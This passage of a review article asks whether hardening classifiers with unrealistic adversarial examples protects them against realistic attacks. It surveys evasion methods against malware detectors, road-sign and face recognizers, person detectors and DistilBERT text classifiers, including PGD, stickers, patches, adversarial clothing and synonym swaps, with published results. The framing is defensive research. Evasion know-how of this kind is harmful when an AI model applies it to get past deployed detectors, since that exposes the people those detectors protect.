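# Do adversarial training examples have to be realistic to protect against real attacks?

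## What makes an adversarial example realistic, and how the question is tested

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give the wrong answer. The usual defence is adversarial training, in which developers create such inputs, label them correctly and train the model on them. Early research dealt mostly with images, where almost any small change to the pixels still leaves a picture. In other domains, most changes produce something broken or impossible. Realistic examples, meaning altered inputs that could exist in the world, take far longer to make than unrealistic ones. Researchers disagree about how far training on unrealistic examples protects a model against real attackers, whose inputs have to be realistic.

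Salijona Dyrmishi's blog post *From Testing to Defenses* illustrates the difference between realistic and unrealistic examples with a malware detector. An attacker alters a malicious file that the detector catches. One altered version gets past the detector but no longer runs, because the change broke the file. Another gets past the detector, runs, locks the victim's computer and asks for a ransom. This working version is realistic (many papers write "realizable") because it can exist in the world and still does what the attacker wants. The broken version is unrealistic because it violates a rule of its domain and no attacker could use it as it stands.

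A defender may still want the broken file because it exposes an error in the detector, and training uses only the file's feature values and the label "malicious". If working malware would exploit the same error, the broken file teaches the model the same thing with much less effort; otherwise, the training is wasted. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022), in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, tested this on text, botnet traffic and Windows malware, and found no general trade-off between realism and protection.

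### Objects, vectors and the missing way back

Most of the vocabulary comes from Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*. The problem space $Z$ contains real objects, such as programs, sentences, network traffic and physical scenes. The feature space $X$ contains the vectors of numbers that a model works on. A feature mapping $\varphi$ turns an object $z$ into its vector $x = \varphi(z)$. For a Windows program, the vector might record which functions the program imports, how many it imports, and how often each byte value occurs.

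Getting from a file to its vector is easy, since the developer wrote the program that does it. Getting from a vector back to a file usually fails, and for two separate reasons. Different files can have the same vector, so the vector does not settle which file to build. And many vectors belong to no file at all, because the features of a real object constrain one another. Simonetto, Dyrmishi and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space*, wrote down rules of this kind for several datasets. In a web address, the host name cannot be longer than the whole address. In a loan application, the monthly installment $I$ follows from the loan amount $L$, the interest rate $R$ and the term $T$:

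$$I = \frac{L \, R \, (1+R)^T}{(1+R)^T - 1}$$

Changing $I$ without changing the loan's other values produces a loan that no bank could issue. A rule that every real object obeys, such as the one linking $I$ to those values, is a domain constraint.

This difficulty mostly doesn't arise with images, because an attacker can set each pixel's value directly and independently of the others. With software, an attacker has to change the program, extract the features, check how the detector's score changed, and try again. Even then, the edit rarely changes only the intended features. Adding one function call, for example, also means adding valid parameters and importing the call's dependencies, which changes the feature vector further. Pierazzi and colleagues call these extra changes side-effect features. The attacker doesn't plan them, and they can raise or lower the score.

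### Three ways to attack, and what "realistic" demands

Dyrmishi and colleagues write down the objective of each kind of attack. Let $H$ be the classifier, $t$ the class the attacker wants (say, "benign"), $x$ the original vector, $\hat{x}$ the altered one, and $D$ a measure of distance. An unconstrained feature-space attack looks for the nearest vector that gets the wanted answer:

$$\text{minimize } D(x, \hat{x}) \quad \text{such that } H(\hat{x}) = t$$

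A constrained feature-space attack has the same objective but adds the condition $\hat{x} \in X_\Omega$, where $\Omega$ is the list of domain constraints and $X_\Omega$ is the set of vectors that satisfy all of them. *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation* (2025) expresses the constraints as inequalities $g_j(x) \leq b_j$.

A problem-space attack leaves the vector alone and edits the object. The attacker looks for a short sequence of transformations $T$:

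$$\text{minimize } |T| \quad \text{such that } H(\varphi(T(z))) = t \ \text{ and } \ T(z) \models \gamma$$

The last condition means that the edited object meets the requirements $\gamma$ for being usable. Pierazzi and colleagues sort those requirements into four.

1. Available transformations. The attacker can make only certain edits. Someone who has a compiled program without its source code can often add material safely but cannot safely take any out.
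2. Preserved semantics. The edited object still does its job. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so in practice this means that the edited program passes a chosen set of tests.
3. Plausibility. A person who inspects the object takes it for a normal member of its kind. This often needs human judges.
4. Robustness to preprocessing. The edit survives routine cleaning that has nothing to do with machine learning, such as image compression or the removal of code that never runs.

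A constrained feature-space attack can still produce unrealistic examples, because the list $\Omega$ may contain mistakes or omissions and because some requirements can't be expressed in terms of the features. A vector may therefore obey every rule on the list without corresponding to a working program. As a result, the same type of attack can be realistic in one domain and unrealistic in another. Dyrmishi and colleagues class a constrained attack on network traffic as realistic because its vectors can always be converted back into raw traffic, but they class one on Windows malware as unrealistic because nothing ensures that a matching program exists.

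Unlike an attacker, though, a defender doesn't need a program that runs, only the feature vector that such a program would have. Tsingenopoulos, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024), in *How to Train your Antivirus*, harden a detector that reads reports of what a program did in a sandbox, an isolated machine for suspicious software. They edit the reports directly, but only in ways that an edited program could have caused, and they carry each change through every part of the report that mentions the same file or registry key.

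### How projected gradient descent works

Several of the comparisons use projected gradient descent (PGD) as the low-compute attack. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made PGD the standard tool for both training and attack. PGD requires computing the gradient of the model's loss, a number that measures how wrong an answer is, with respect to the input.

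1. Start from the original vector $x$, or from a random point close to it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss, which gives for each feature the direction of change that makes the model more wrong.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move every feature by a small step $\alpha$ in its direction.
4. If the result now lies further from $x$ than the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ allows, pull it back to the edge of the permitted region.
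5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds.

As a formula, with $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\Pi$ for the pulling-back:

$$x^{k+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^k + \alpha \,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^k, y))\big)$$

Here $S$ is the set of permitted changes. For images it is typically an $\ell_\infty$ ball, in which every pixel may move by at most $\varepsilon$. The projection checks only distance. Suppose that a record of network traffic shows 10 connections, 100 bytes per connection and 1,000 bytes in total (invented numbers). Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of a rule that real traffic obeys, which is that total bytes equal connections times bytes per connection. If the gradient points toward fewer connections and more bytes, one step of size 1 gives 9 connections, 101 bytes each and 1,001 bytes in total. But 9 times 101 is 909, so PGD has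 found a vector that is close to the original but that no network could record.

Simonetto and colleagues ran PGD against a neural network that detects botnet traffic. Every resulting example fooled the network, but none obeyed the domain constraints. They then used a mathematical solver to look for the nearest vector that did obey them. The solver found one for every botnet example, but none of the repaired vectors fooled the network. A genetic algorithm that treated the constraints as a goal from the start succeeded on every botnet example and on 97.48% of the examples in a loan dataset.

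### Training on the worst case, and two cheaper substitutes

Adversarial training in the sense of Mądry and colleagues solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which finds the permitted change $\delta$ that maximizes the model's loss on each training example $x$ with label $y$, drawn from the data $\mathcal{D}$. The outer part is the training, which adjusts the parameters to minimize the average loss under these worst-case changes. PGD approximately solves the inner problem. Because the model changes with every update, training has to generate new adversarial examples throughout.

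That makes adversarial training slow. Dyrmishi and colleagues cite an estimate that it takes 8 to 10 times as much computation as ordinary training, and they distinguish it from two substitutes. In adversarial retraining, the developer attacks the finished model once, adds the resulting examples to the original data, and trains again on the combined set. This works with any type of model, including those without gradients. In adversarial fine-tuning, the developer trains on clean data for some passes and on adversarial examples for the rest. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, use a method in between. They attack the model, add the new examples, and retrain, repeating this until the attack finds nothing new or they reach a set number of rounds. The term "adversarial hardening" covers all of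 these methods.

The choice of method affects what a result can prove. Training a model on one batch of old attacks does not solve the min-max problem, even approximately, so the model's failure is weak evidence of what full adversarial training on the same kind of example would have done. Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2024) make this criticism of much of the earlier malware research in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers*. It also applies to the 2022 study, which used fine-tuning for text, adversarial training for botnet traffic and one-off retraining for Windows malware, so its three domains differ in method as well as subject. *From Testing to Defenses* acknowledges that each domain had only one model type, hardening strategy and set of features, and that the results may not carry over to others.

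### Why impossible examples might be enough, and why they might not

The case for training on impossible examples starts from a result by Pierazzi and colleagues, who prove that a realistic attack on an object can exist only if some change to its feature vector, within the domain constraints, fools the model. So if no such change fools the model, no realistic attack will. A defender can therefore use a training set $S$ that includes every change a real attacker could cause, along with any number of impossible ones. A model that is right everywhere in $S$ is also right on the real attacks. Doan, Yang and colleagues rely on this reasoning for malware in *Feature-Space Bayesian Adversarial Learning Improved Malware Detector Robustness*, where they hold that a network that is robust in feature space is therefore robust in problem space.

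This argument is valid, but it relies on two questionable premises, that $S$ contains the real attacks and that training makes the model correct throughout $S$.

The set $S$ is nearly always a ball around the original example. A ball includes examples an attacker could not produce, because it ignores the domain constraints, and it excludes some that an attacker could produce, because it limits distance. In the traffic record above, the botnet's operator can open five more connections of 100 bytes each, for a total of 15 connections and 1,500 bytes. The new record is valid, but its byte count is 500 units from the original. A budget of 1 therefore excludes it, even though the same budget allows the impossible record.

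For malware, the distance between the original file and the altered one is a poor guide to which changes an attacker can make. Tong and colleagues point out that adding any number of instructions that do nothing is a huge change by the usual measures but takes the attacker no effort, whereas deleting a single JavaScript tag may disable the attack. According to *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025), padding a program with useless sections or system calls can shift almost any feature that a detector collects without running the program. Pierazzi and colleagues tested the point on Android by attacking a detector built to force attackers into changing more features. They did have to change more, but they still produced an evasive version of every malicious app that their tool could process.

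Enlarging the ball until everything fits does not work, because at some radius the ball around a malicious program starts to include the vectors of harmless ones, and the min-max formula then requires the model to call those malicious too. *Adversarial training with restricted data manipulation* (Benfield, Coniglio and colleagues, 2025) describes a related failure in models that treat defence as a game between learner and adversary. If nothing restricts the adversary, its data can become "nonsensical", and a classifier trained against it becomes too pessimistic.

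The other premise fails less obviously, because training checks only the points in $S$ that PGD happens to find. Mądry and colleagues have good evidence that this matters little for images. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual examples, and the final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers. They add that isolated points with higher loss may still exist. Their evidence comes from handwritten digits and small photographs, whose features change smoothly. An attacker who edits programs makes discrete changes and needs no gradient, so there is less reason to think that the points PGD finds represent the ones he would reach.

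Training may also fail to make a model robust throughout $S$, and the guarantee holds only where the worst-case loss is close to zero. In the same experiments, the best model for digits kept more than 89% robust accuracy (the share of adversarial examples it still classified correctly) against the strongest attacks, while the model for photographs kept 46%. The model was not robust within the ball on more than half of those photographs, so containment gives no guarantee for them.

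Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that a model should be trained on all the changes that are feasible for the attacker, and on only those. Including every feasible change follows from the containment logic, but excluding impossible ones makes sense only if they do harm or at least take up effort, and the support for that is mixed. The researchers argue that training that ignores what an attacker can do will explore stretches of the decision boundary where no evasion takes place. They also note that adversarial training can lower clean performance (how well the model does on unaltered inputs) and weaken a model against attacks other than the one it trained on, though those risks come with realistic training examples too. Bostani and colleagues, working on Android malware, find that realistic examples help preserve clean performance, while their benefit for robustness depends on the model,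 the features and the training settings.

### The comparison that the cases share

Experiments are needed to settle whether examples in the ball differ enough from realistic ones to matter, and most of the evidence comes from one experimental design. Researchers take three versions of a model: one with no defence, one hardened on unrealistic examples, and one hardened on the same number of realistic examples. They then run a realistic attack against all three and compare their robust accuracy.

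Tong and colleagues used an earlier form of this test on PDF malware. They call the attack used in training a proxy for the attack that the defender fears. They harden one model against the proxy and another against the feared attack, then run the feared attack from scratch against the proxy-trained model, so that the attacker can adapt to the defence. They consider the proxy good if that model resists the feared attack about as well as the model trained against it.

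The undefended model shows how much room there was for improvement. If it already resists most attacks, a high score for a hardened version means little, and Bostani and colleagues list neglecting this baseline among the common flaws in the field. The model hardened on realistic examples shows what was achievable. If both hardened models had failed, the cause might have been the features or the type of model, and the failure couldn't have been attributed to a lack of realism.

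The model hardened with realistic examples has usually trained on the same attack that researchers then use to test it. Part of any gap between it and the model hardened with unrealistic examples may therefore come from familiarity with that attack rather than from realism. To separate the two effects, researchers need a second realistic attack that neither model has seen, and many studies lack one.

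People often confuse whether less realistic examples give less protection with whether they take fewer resources to make. Comparing equal numbers of examples answers only the first question, and only for the attack in the test. Unrealistic examples take fewer resources, so a defender with a fixed budget can make many more of them. Dyrmishi and colleagues therefore ran separate tests in which the unrealistic attack could supply several times as many examples as the realistic one.

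Training on less realistic examples could even give broader protection, because a tool for making working malware uses a small set of edits, and a model can learn those edits and little else. Tong and colleagues treat breadth of protection as a separate question, which they call "generalizability", and test each hardened model against a series of realistic attacks. *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?* (2022), a study of malware detectors, found that retraining on feature-space attacks gave poor protection against attacks on real programs. Retraining on a real attack that rewrites Smali code, a readable form of Android program code, did help against another attack on Smali code. But not every model retrained on one realistic attack withstood the others.

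## Image classifiers: pixel noise in training, stickers and patches in the world

Nearly any grid of pixel values is a picture, so an altered image is unrealistic only when the attacker can't get it to the model. Suppose a car's camera feeds images to a road-sign classifier. PGD fools the classifier by slightly shifting every pixel, including those showing the sky and the road behind the sign. An attacker at the junction can change the sign's surface as strongly as they like with printed stickers, but they can't change the sky or control each pixel to within a few shades.

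Whether an example is realistic depends on what the attacker can change. Someone who uploads an image file to a website controls every pixel and could add faint noise to the whole image, but it is less clear why they would keep the noise invisible.

### Few attackers need faint noise

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) raised this objection to most research on defending image classifiers. They found that well over fifty papers used the same rules, under which the attacker receives an image drawn at random from the data and may make any change smaller than a fixed bound. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to keep the changed image indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling case.

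The actual attackers they describe face quite different limits. Someone who illegally streams a boxing match has to get past software that compares video with copyrighted footage, but the viewers want to watch the match and will put up with cropping or a re-filmed television screen. A spammer who hides an advertisement in a picture draws the picture from scratch, so there is no original for it to resemble. People whose faces are on a building's blacklist can wear any disguise that the guards take for a real face. Even when an attacker wants a change to be hard to notice, pixel distance is a poor measure of how noticeable it is. Shifting a whole picture sideways by one pixel is subtle to a human viewer but, for most images, a large change by the usual measures.

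The objection also applies to some of the attacks that researchers call physical. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. A self-driving car has to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues similarly expect an intruder to prefer a good prosthetic disguise, which also fools the guard, to glasses that fool only the software. Adversarial stickers and glasses are realistic in that someone could use them, but it is much less certain that anyone would.

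Even if no attacker uses faint noise, a defender may still hope that a model hardened on it will resist stickers too.

### Noise-trained models against glasses and stickers

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested that hope. They used three well-known attacks. One prints an adversarial pattern on eyeglass frames to fool face recognition. Another puts stickers on a stop sign. The third, the adversarial patch, is a single square designed to push the classifier toward a chosen answer when it sits on any object. All three fit one formula:

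$$\max_\delta \ L(f(x + M\delta;\, \theta),\, y)$$

Here $M$ is a mask, a grid of ones where the attacker may change the image $x$ and zeros everywhere else. Inside the mask, the change $\delta$ can be as strong as the attacker wants. PGD noise, by contrast, changes every pixel, but only slightly.

The researchers added the glasses, stickers and patches to digital images, without printing any of them. They argue that this makes the test harder for the defender, because a printed sticker also has to work despite changes of viewpoint and printing errors.

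The face experiments used a network that recognized ten people and classified 98.94% of unaltered test images correctly. It was then trained against PGD noise that changed each pixel by up to 4 or 8 shades on a 255-shade scale. The most robust version's accuracy fell below 40% against strong eyeglass attacks, although the frames covered only 6.5% of the picture. That version also classified fewer than 70% of unaltered faces correctly. Starting with a small noise limit and repeatedly doubling it preserved more accuracy on unaltered faces but made the network less robust.

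They also tried randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to the training images, then classifies many noisy copies of each new image and takes the most common answer. Its accuracy stayed below 20% even against fairly weak eyeglass attacks.

The table below shows the results on stop signs after 1,000 steps of the sticker attack. The last two rows are for the researchers' own method, which trains on rectangles.

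| Training | Unaltered signs of all kinds | Stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.69% | 25% |
| PGD noise, up to 16 shades | 96.95% | 42.5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 98.22% | 62.5% |
| Rectangles, full search | 92.51% | 90.5% |
| Rectangles, faster search | 95.82% | 84% |

The sticker test used only 40 stop signs. The undefended model got 10 right and the best noise-trained model got 17, a small difference for so few signs. Most of the other noise-trained models barely improved on the undefended one. The best rectangle-trained model got roughly 36 right, and its lead over the best noise-trained model is much harder to attribute to chance.

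Wu and colleagues checked whether noise training had failed against stickers because resisting noise was too hard to learn, or because the model learned it and the resistance didn't carry over. They attacked the same models with PGD noise. When the noise could change each pixel by up to 8 shades, the model trained with a budget of 16 still classified 86.76% of traffic signs correctly, compared with 24.65% for the undefended model. The trained model had therefore learned to resist noise, but only changes within its training budget, which didn't guarantee resistance to stickers. A black sticker on a white letter changes the pixels it covers by about 255 shades, far more than the 16 allowed in training.

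In one test on face images, noise training made the model less robust to small patches. When a patch covered 5% of the image, the undefended model had 80.69% robust accuracy and the noise-trained model had 48.26%. The undefended model still led at 10% coverage, 41.21% to 34.38%, and fell behind only when the patch covered 15%. On traffic signs, the same kind of training helped at every patch size. A defender who had tested noise training only on signs would therefore have wrongly expected it to help against small patches on faces.

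### Training on rectangles

Glasses and stickers look very different, but both cover part of the picture with something new. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion has to keep that part small, though it can have almost any shape and position. From this, Wu and colleagues derived an artificial attack for use in training, the rectangular occlusion attack. It works in these steps:

1. Fix the size of a rectangle. For faces, it covered about 10% of a 224 × 224 pixel image, and for traffic signs about 5% of a 32 × 32 pixel image.
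2. Place a plain grey rectangle at one position after another across the image, moving five pixels at a time for faces and two for signs. Record the model's loss at each position and keep the position where it is highest.
3. Hold the rectangle there and run PGD on the pixels inside it, with a budget of half the full brightness range. Leave every other pixel alone.
4. Train on the result, as in ordinary adversarial training.

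Running PGD at every possible position would find stronger rectangles but would be very slow, so the researchers first used a grey rectangle to find a sensitive spot. Even that takes one pass through the network per position, so they also tried a shortcut. They computed the gradient of the loss for the unaltered image, added up its squared values inside each possible rectangle, and tried the grey rectangle only at the highest-scoring positions, 30 for faces and 10 for signs. On stop signs, the shortcut lowered robust accuracy by 6.5 points and recovered some of the accuracy lost on unaltered images.

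Rectangle training also beat both noise-based methods against the eyeglass attack. Against patches that covered 20% of a face image, twice the area of the rectangles used in training, the best rectangle-trained model was 92.19% accurate, compared with 23.54% for the noise-trained model and 9.76% for the undefended one. The rectangle-trained model's accuracy fell to 31.34% when patches covered 25% of the image.

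The rectangle isn't a realistic attack either. The search can place it anywhere in the picture, including half on the sign and half on the background. PGD computes a new pattern for every photograph, without accounting for what a printer can reproduce or how the colours look from another angle. On faces, one of the places where the search put the rectangle was across the upper lip, where nobody would wear it. But it resembles the real attacks in making strong changes to one small area and none elsewhere. That was enough for the protection to extend to other shapes, including a heart, a large triangle, and a combination of triangles and a circle. Tong and colleagues had found something similar for PDF malware, where training on an abstract attack worked well once the attack preserved what the malware needs to function.

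Wu and colleagues didn't train a model on the glasses or the stickers themselves, so their results don't show how close rectangle training comes to training on the exact attack. This matters little for stop signs, where the 90.5% result leaves little room for improvement. Familiarity with the exact test attack also can't explain the result, because the model trained only on rectangles.

Each kind of training mostly protected against the kind of change it used. Under PGD noise of 4 shades, the rectangle-trained face models had robust accuracy between 0.43% and 3.40%, compared with 1.70% for the undefended model. Training on rectangles gave some protection against noise on traffic signs, but at 16 shades every rectangle-trained model was below 8%.

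These scores date from 2019 and come from a small road-sign network and a face recognizer for ten people, so they are weak evidence of how a current system would perform. The comparison between the two forms of training is still useful, though later work on detectors complicates it.

### How far protection carries over

Two other studies from the same period varied the type of image change more systematically, though neither used attacks on physical objects. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) adversarially trained 48 models on a 100-class set of photographs and evaluated them against eight attacks. Three added noise, with its size measured by a different distance in each. The others warped the image, altered its JPEG compression, or covered it with simulated fog, snow or a striped texture, each optimized to cause errors.

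Raw accuracy would have made weak attacks look like good defences, so the researchers divided it by what matched training can achieve. For a model $M$ and an attack $A$ at six strengths $\varepsilon_1, \dots, \varepsilon_6$, the score is

$$\text{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k, M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \text{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}$$

where Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack and ATA is the best accuracy of any model trained against that same attack. This puts a number on the test of a proxy attack that Tong and colleagues used. A score of 100 means that training on something else protected as well as training on the attack itself.

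The undefended model scored an average of 14.0 against the six attacks that the researchers held back as unforeseen. Training on $\ell_\infty$ noise, which limits the change to each pixel, raised this average to 42.3 at a budget of 4 shades, but larger budgets lowered it again, to 31.8 at 32 shades. Over the same range, the score against $\ell_\infty$ noise itself rose from 72.1 to 88.1, so a developer who tested only against that noise would have missed the decline in average protection against the six unforeseen attacks.

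Training on noise limited by the $\ell_2$ distance, which restricts the total change but lets a few pixels change a lot, did better, scoring 50.7. It helped against warping, snow and stripes, which look nothing like the noise, but not much against fog. Training on both kinds of noise at once took twice the computation and added 0.2 points. For the attacks Kang and colleagues tried, training on noise therefore gave about half the benefit of matched training. A later version of the benchmark, *Evaluating Robustness to Unforeseen Adversarial Attacks*, contains eighteen new attacks. According to its abstract, a wide range of techniques can improve robustness to attacks outside the training set.

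If the trouble is that balls of pixel noise have the wrong shape, a defender can try measuring distance differently. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, did this with a distance meant to follow human vision. They feed two images into a neural network, collect the normalized activations of its internal layers in a vector $\phi$, and measure how far apart the vectors are:

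$$d(x_1, x_2) = \lVert \phi(x_1) - \phi(x_2) \rVert_2$$

To check the measure, they showed people pairs of images, one natural and one altered, and asked whether the two were the same. With the best network, the average distance for each type and strength of attack correlated at 0.94 with how often people noticed the change. Perceptual adversarial training solves the usual min-max problem but uses this distance to limit the change.

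The researchers tested the perceptually trained model against five attacks it had not seen in training: two kinds of pixel noise, warping, recolouring and JPEG changes. They counted an image as safe only if the model classified it correctly under all five. By this measure, 32.5% of images were safe with perceptual training, compared with 12.3% with training on $\ell_2$ noise and 0.5% with training on $\ell_\infty$ noise. The $\ell_\infty$ model was 55.7% accurate against its own noise but only 4.6% accurate against warping. The perceptual model was less accurate against that noise, at 45.0%, but reached 51.3% against warping. It was also less accurate on unaltered images, at 72.6% compared with 81.7% for the $\ell_\infty$ model.

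Laidlaw and colleagues attribute the gain to the way perceptual distance groups attacks. Attacks that people find about equally visible can lie at very different pixel distances from the original image, so a pixel limit large enough to include them all would be too large to train on. Their perceptual distances are similar, so a moderate limit includes most of them. This makes broader training practical, at least for subtle changes, but the researchers exclude patches such as stickers, which can be plainly visible, from the changes their method is meant to cover. Even among the changes it is meant to cover, their strongest attack reduced the perceptual model's accuracy to 2.4%.

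### Detectors and adversarial clothing

More recent work has moved to object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a scene and name it. The realistic attacks in *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) hide a person from the detector with a printed patch or with one of two kinds of clothing, AdvTexture and AdvCaT, whose patterns cover most of the body. The score is average precision, a measure of detection accuracy out of 100. The attacker knows the whole model, including its defence.

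| Training of the detector | Patch | AdvTexture | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise over the whole image | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Square patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Square patches and faint noise | 72.8 | 24.9 | 19.5 |
| Selected parts of patches and faint noise | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

The second row shows that training on faint noise can help against real attacks, even though the noise itself can't be worn. It raised the detector's score against adversarial clothing from near zero to 30.5 and 39.6. Ten defences that don't rely on adversarial training, most of them designed for patches, scored 6.0 at best. The third row shows that training on examples with the spatial form of a real attack may not help. Square patches share that form with the printed patch, but training on them alone was no better than no defence, even against that patch.

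Patches alone failed here, although rectangles had worked so well for Wu and colleagues. The tasks and models differ, so the reason is uncertain, but the way positions were chosen may partly explain it. Wu and colleagues looked for the spot where a rectangle would do the most damage, while the 2025 study put its plain squares in random places within each object's box. The changes inside those squares were also half as strong.

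The full method, in the last row, divides each patch into 64 parts and keeps the half where the gradient is largest. When Li and colleagues kept a random half instead, the score against AdvTexture fell from 63.3 to 14.2. (The paper reports both 63.3 and the table's 60.2 for the full method.) Training on examples with the right shape can still do little to protect a model if they miss the places where it is weak.

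Faint noise seems to help in a way that patches can't, because it covers the whole image while leaving the object recognizable. A large patch with strong changes can hide the object completely. The researchers tried larger patches, which are more like clothing, to prepare the model for clothing attacks. Doubling the side length lowered the score against AdvTexture from 50.8 to 24.6, and even lowered the score against the printed patch from 78.3 to 63.4.

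The benefit of noise alone also depended heavily on the detector. On FCOS, a single-stage detector, noise training lowered the score against the printed patch from 53.9 to 29.9 but raised the score against AdvTexture from 0.0 to 30.1. On DN-DETR, which uses a transformer, it raised the score against the patch from 2.4 to 23.5 but gave no protection against clothing. The combined method did better than noise alone against all three attacks on both detectors, though for FCOS against the patch it scored only slightly higher than no defence (58.0 compared with 53.9).

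These results support a weaker version of the 2019 finding. Training on faint noise alone doesn't reliably protect a model against physical attacks, and it can make the model worse. But matching the spatial form of those attacks isn't enough either. The best training examples so far combine strong local changes with noise that no physical attacker could produce.

Most of this evidence comes from digital tests. For a physical test, Li and colleagues ran their detector on four videos of people in adversarial clothing. It found the wearers in most frames, while the undefended detector often missed them, but the paper gives no scores for the videos. Attack methods are also still developing. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and Wang (2026) optimize one patch against several detectors at once, so that it will also fool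 detectors the attacker has never had access to.

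## Text classifiers: misspellings against synonyms

Unlike the attacker with stickers at the junction, someone who posts a comment or a review controls every character they submit. But a spelling corrector may undo their changes before the text reaches the classifier, and human readers may miss the message or suspect that a machine rewrote it. Whether an altered text is realistic therefore depends on its readers and on the software that cleans it, and researchers disagree about which alterations are realistic.

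For their text experiment, Dyrmishi and colleagues classed misspellings as unrealistic and synonyms as realistic, then tested whether training on misspellings protects a model against synonym attacks.

### Three attacks on a film review

The misspelling attack, DeepWordBug, changes characters in the words that most influence the classifier's decision. It could turn the review "poorly executed comedy" into "pKorly executed comedy". A person can still read the first word, but the classifier may not recognize it.

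TextFooler keeps the spelling correct and changes the words. From the same review it could produce "faintly executed comedy". It works roughly as follows:

1. Rank the words by how much the classifier's answer depends on them.
2. For the top word, look up replacements in a table of word vectors built to place synonyms close together and antonyms far apart.
3. Discard replacements that move the meaning of the whole sentence too far, as measured by a second neural network.
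4. Make the swap that helps most, and go on to the next word until the classifier gives the wrong answer.

The third attack, PWWS, would also look for a synonym for an influential word such as "poorly". It differs from TextFooler in how it chooses the words and the order in which it replaces them.

The labels "realistic" and "unrealistic" are based on four requirements from *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020). The altered text should keep its meaning, add no grammatical errors, stay close to the original at the character level, and not look tampered with. According to Dyrmishi and colleagues, synonym attacks meet all four requirements and DeepWordBug doesn't. As a check, they ran the successful examples through LanguageTool, a proofreading service, to correct the spelling. This filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's examples but only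 7.31% of TextFooler's.

### What training on misspellings achieved

The researchers used DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of the language model BERT, on three datasets: Rotten Tomatoes (positive and negative film reviews), Tweet Offensive (offensive and inoffensive tweets) and AG News (news items in four categories). They hardened each model by fine-tuning it for one epoch, or full pass, on the clean training texts and four on adversarial versions. The adversarial versions contained DeepWordBug's misspellings for one model and TextFooler's synonyms for the other.

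The table gives robust accuracy in percent. The last column shows how much of the benefit of realistic training the misspellings delivered, calculated from the published scores $a$ as

$$\frac{a_{\text{misspellings}} - a_{\text{undefended}}}{a_{\text{synonyms}} - a_{\text{undefended}}}$$

| Dataset | Test attack | Undefended | Trained on misspellings | Trained on synonyms | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
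| Rotten Tomatoes | TextFooler | 5.49 | 9.34 | 17.72 | 31% |
| Rotten Tomatoes | PWWS | 12.22 | 19.57 | 27.51 | 48% |
| Tweet Offensive | TextFooler | 11.56 | 19.20 | 43.21 | 24% |
| Tweet Offensive | PWWS | 18.45 | 28.01 | 44.95 | 36% |
| AG News | TextFooler | 16.07 | 17.29 | 26.14 | 12% |
| AG News | PWWS | 32.37 | 39.87 | 45.72 | 56% |

Misspellings helped in all six comparisons, but their gains were never much more than half of those from synonyms. The smallest gain, 1.22 points on AG News, amounts to about a dozen of the 1,000 test texts and could be due to chance.

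The PWWS rows are the fairer comparison, because neither hardened model had trained on PWWS. On every dataset, misspellings delivered a larger share of the gain against PWWS than against TextFooler, so part of TextFooler's advantage probably comes from training on the same attack used in the test. Some of the remaining gap may have a similar cause, since PWWS, like TextFooler, swaps synonyms.

Dyrmishi and colleagues write that training on misspellings leaves a model up to 16.94% less robust. That figure is the difference in percentage points against PWWS on Tweet Offensive, but their scores against TextFooler on the same dataset differ by 24 points.

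Neither kind of training made the models safe. The best score in the table is below 46%, so even in that case most attacks succeeded. The effect on clean performance was small, and the researchers call it negligible, but training on misspellings lowered performance by almost 4 points on Tweet Offensive, and training on synonyms lowered it by about 3 on Rotten Tomatoes.

### Four times as many misspellings

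The researchers extended DeepWordBug training from 5 epochs to 20, with new examples in each, to see whether more misspellings would close the gap. Robust accuracy fluctuated but never reached the level TextFooler training achieved in 5 epochs. By their timings, a DeepWordBug example took 0.15 seconds to generate and a TextFooler example 0.7, so 20 epochs of DeepWordBug training spent about as much time generating attacks as 5 epochs of TextFooler training. Training on misspellings therefore gave less robustness than training on synonyms, both at equal numbers of examples and at roughly equal generation time.

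To explain this, the researchers looked at where the examples lie in the undefended model's last hidden layer, which represents each text as a vector. They gave each attack a dispersion score, the sum of the distances from its examples to their common centre.

| Original texts | DeepWordBug | TextFooler |
|---|---|---|
| Negative film reviews | 173,899 | 241,840 |
| Positive film reviews | 155,892 | 267,629 |
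| Offensive tweets | 221,589 | 452,303 |
| Inoffensive tweets | 379,399 | 401,270 |

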